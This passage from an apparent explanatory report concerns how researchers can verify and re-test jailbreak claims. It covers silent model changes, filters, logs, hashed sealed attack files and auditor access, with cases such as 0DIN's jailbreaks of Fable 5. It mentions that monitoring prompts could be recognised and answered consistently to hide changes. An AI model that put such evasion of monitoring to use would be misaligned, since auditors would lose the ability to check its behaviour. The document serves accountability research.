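They monitored 53 inexpensive services this way for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of these changes in its changelog. It was now sending requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one. The announcement was a useful check on the method, and the switch shows how much a model can change while customers keep requesting the same name.

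### What these tests can't tell

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change, because a new safety measure, a cheaper way of running the model and a bug can all alter the answers. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes in 2025, but two didn't reply and two declined to share details.

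The tests are also bad at detecting filters. A filter that reacts only to attacks won't affect the answer to the letter "x", so a developer could block a jailbreak completely without changing the results of these tests. Retraining is much easier to detect. When Gao and colleagues trained a model on computer code, its continuations of Wikipedia articles also changed measurably.

This difference could help explain a failed re-test. If an attack stops working and the model's ordinary answers stay the same, a filter is the more likely explanation. If the ordinary answers have changed too, the developer has probably altered the weights, the system prompt or the software that runs the model, but that alteration may not be what stopped the attack.

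A result of "no change" also doesn't prove that a model is unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test by Gao and colleagues on unofficial services that claim to offer well-known closed models. At one of them, both GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini gave different answers from OpenAI's official versions. But the paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts the auditors chose. Nobody should re-test an attack through an unofficial service, since the attack might fail simply because it reached the wrong model.

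A company that wanted to hide its changes could recognise the monitoring prompts and keep its answers to them constant. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, because inconsistencies elsewhere could reveal the changes. Companies can also obstruct monitoring without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, which made one-token tests there impossible. Hidden reasoning also obstructs monitoring, because the auditor can't see the first word the model writes.

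### Logs and sealed attack files

The easiest precaution is to keep a good log. Besides the basic record that proves an attack worked once, researchers should save every answer, the number of tries and the judge's instructions, so that anyone can later apply a different judge. If they also save ten answers to each of 25 ordinary prompts, a later team can use the test by Gao and colleagues to check whether the model has changed. Researchers should save this data at the time of the attack, even though almost nobody needs it then, because nobody can collect it afterwards.

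A log is still only the researchers' own account, and it's easy to fake. A dated confirmation from the developer, like the one Dropbox got from OpenAI, is better evidence.

Researchers may have good reasons not to publish a working attack. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues withhold the attack prompts, the code and the detailed set-up of the judge. Approved auditors and researchers can get access to this material, along with the models' answers, the human labels and the scores. Withholding the prompts keeps them away from attackers and stops developers from training their models on the test. By the time of publication, one member organisation had reviewed the attacks, but a review by someone with no connection to the benchmark would be more convincing.

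Sealing works less well for closed models because the developer gets a copy of any secret prompt a researcher sends. This is partly why the benchmark covers only open-weight models, where MLCommons can control who keeps the data. MLCommons also wanted to avoid terms of service that may forbid adversarial testing. It still lost two of the ten models it had selected because the company hosting them changed its offering. Someone with enough hardware could still download and test those two, which wouldn't be possible with a withdrawn closed model.

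A researcher who can't publish an attack can still publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing it. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and changing a single character of the file would produce a different code. If the researcher later gives the file to an auditor, the auditor can confirm that it's the same one. This proves that the attack existed when the hash was published and hasn't changed since, but not that it ever worked.

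### Access to old models and to the company

A sealed file is much more useful if the old system still exists. Anthropic could let approved researchers re-test attacks on the retired models whose weights it has promised to keep, if it also kept the safeguards and software settings. If the researchers could also see the models' internal representations, they could test explanations of why an attack worked.

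Keeping old models available takes up expensive hardware, and some have known weaknesses that would make a company reluctant to offer them again. A cheaper option is for the developer to run a fixed set of attacks on each snapshot just before retiring it, with an outside auditor present, and publish the success rates. This would preserve the rates for known attacks, but nobody could test new attacks on the snapshot later.

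Independent assessors working inside the company could find out what the developer changed. The other methods, including any amount of testing from outside, leave this open. With access to the change log, assessors could see, for example, that engineers added a filter on a certain day, then turn it off in a test system and run the attack again. If the attack worked only with the filter off, there would be little doubt that the filter was blocking it.

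The drawback is that the public has to trust the assessors, and the company usually chooses them and decides what they can see. A bare verdict, like CAISI's on Fable 5's safeguards, is of limited use. Assessors would need the right to publish at least the date and kind of a change and the success rates before and after it, even if the company dislikes the result.

### Claims without any evidence to check

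Some claims about jailbreaks, such as those in the unpublished Amazon report on Fable 5, include nothing outsiders can re-test. Outsiders couldn't be sure which attack had led to the government's order against the model. Four days after the order, 0DIN attributed it to a viral jailbreak by Pliny the Liberator, while CNAS and others pointed to researchers at Amazon.

If the details of an attack are withheld, a later failure to reproduce it is not evidence either way, because nobody knows whether the second team tried the same thing. The developer's denial also can't settle the matter. The claim can still be true, and secrecy is sometimes the right choice.

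0DIN's 11 jailbreaks of Fable 5 are in much the same position. 0DIN could make its count far more useful, without helping attackers, by publishing the size of the catalogue, a hash of each entry and the number of tries, and by letting an independent auditor read the saved answers. The auditor could then confirm that the 11 successes were real and came from Fable 5, even though Anthropic has since changed the safeguards.
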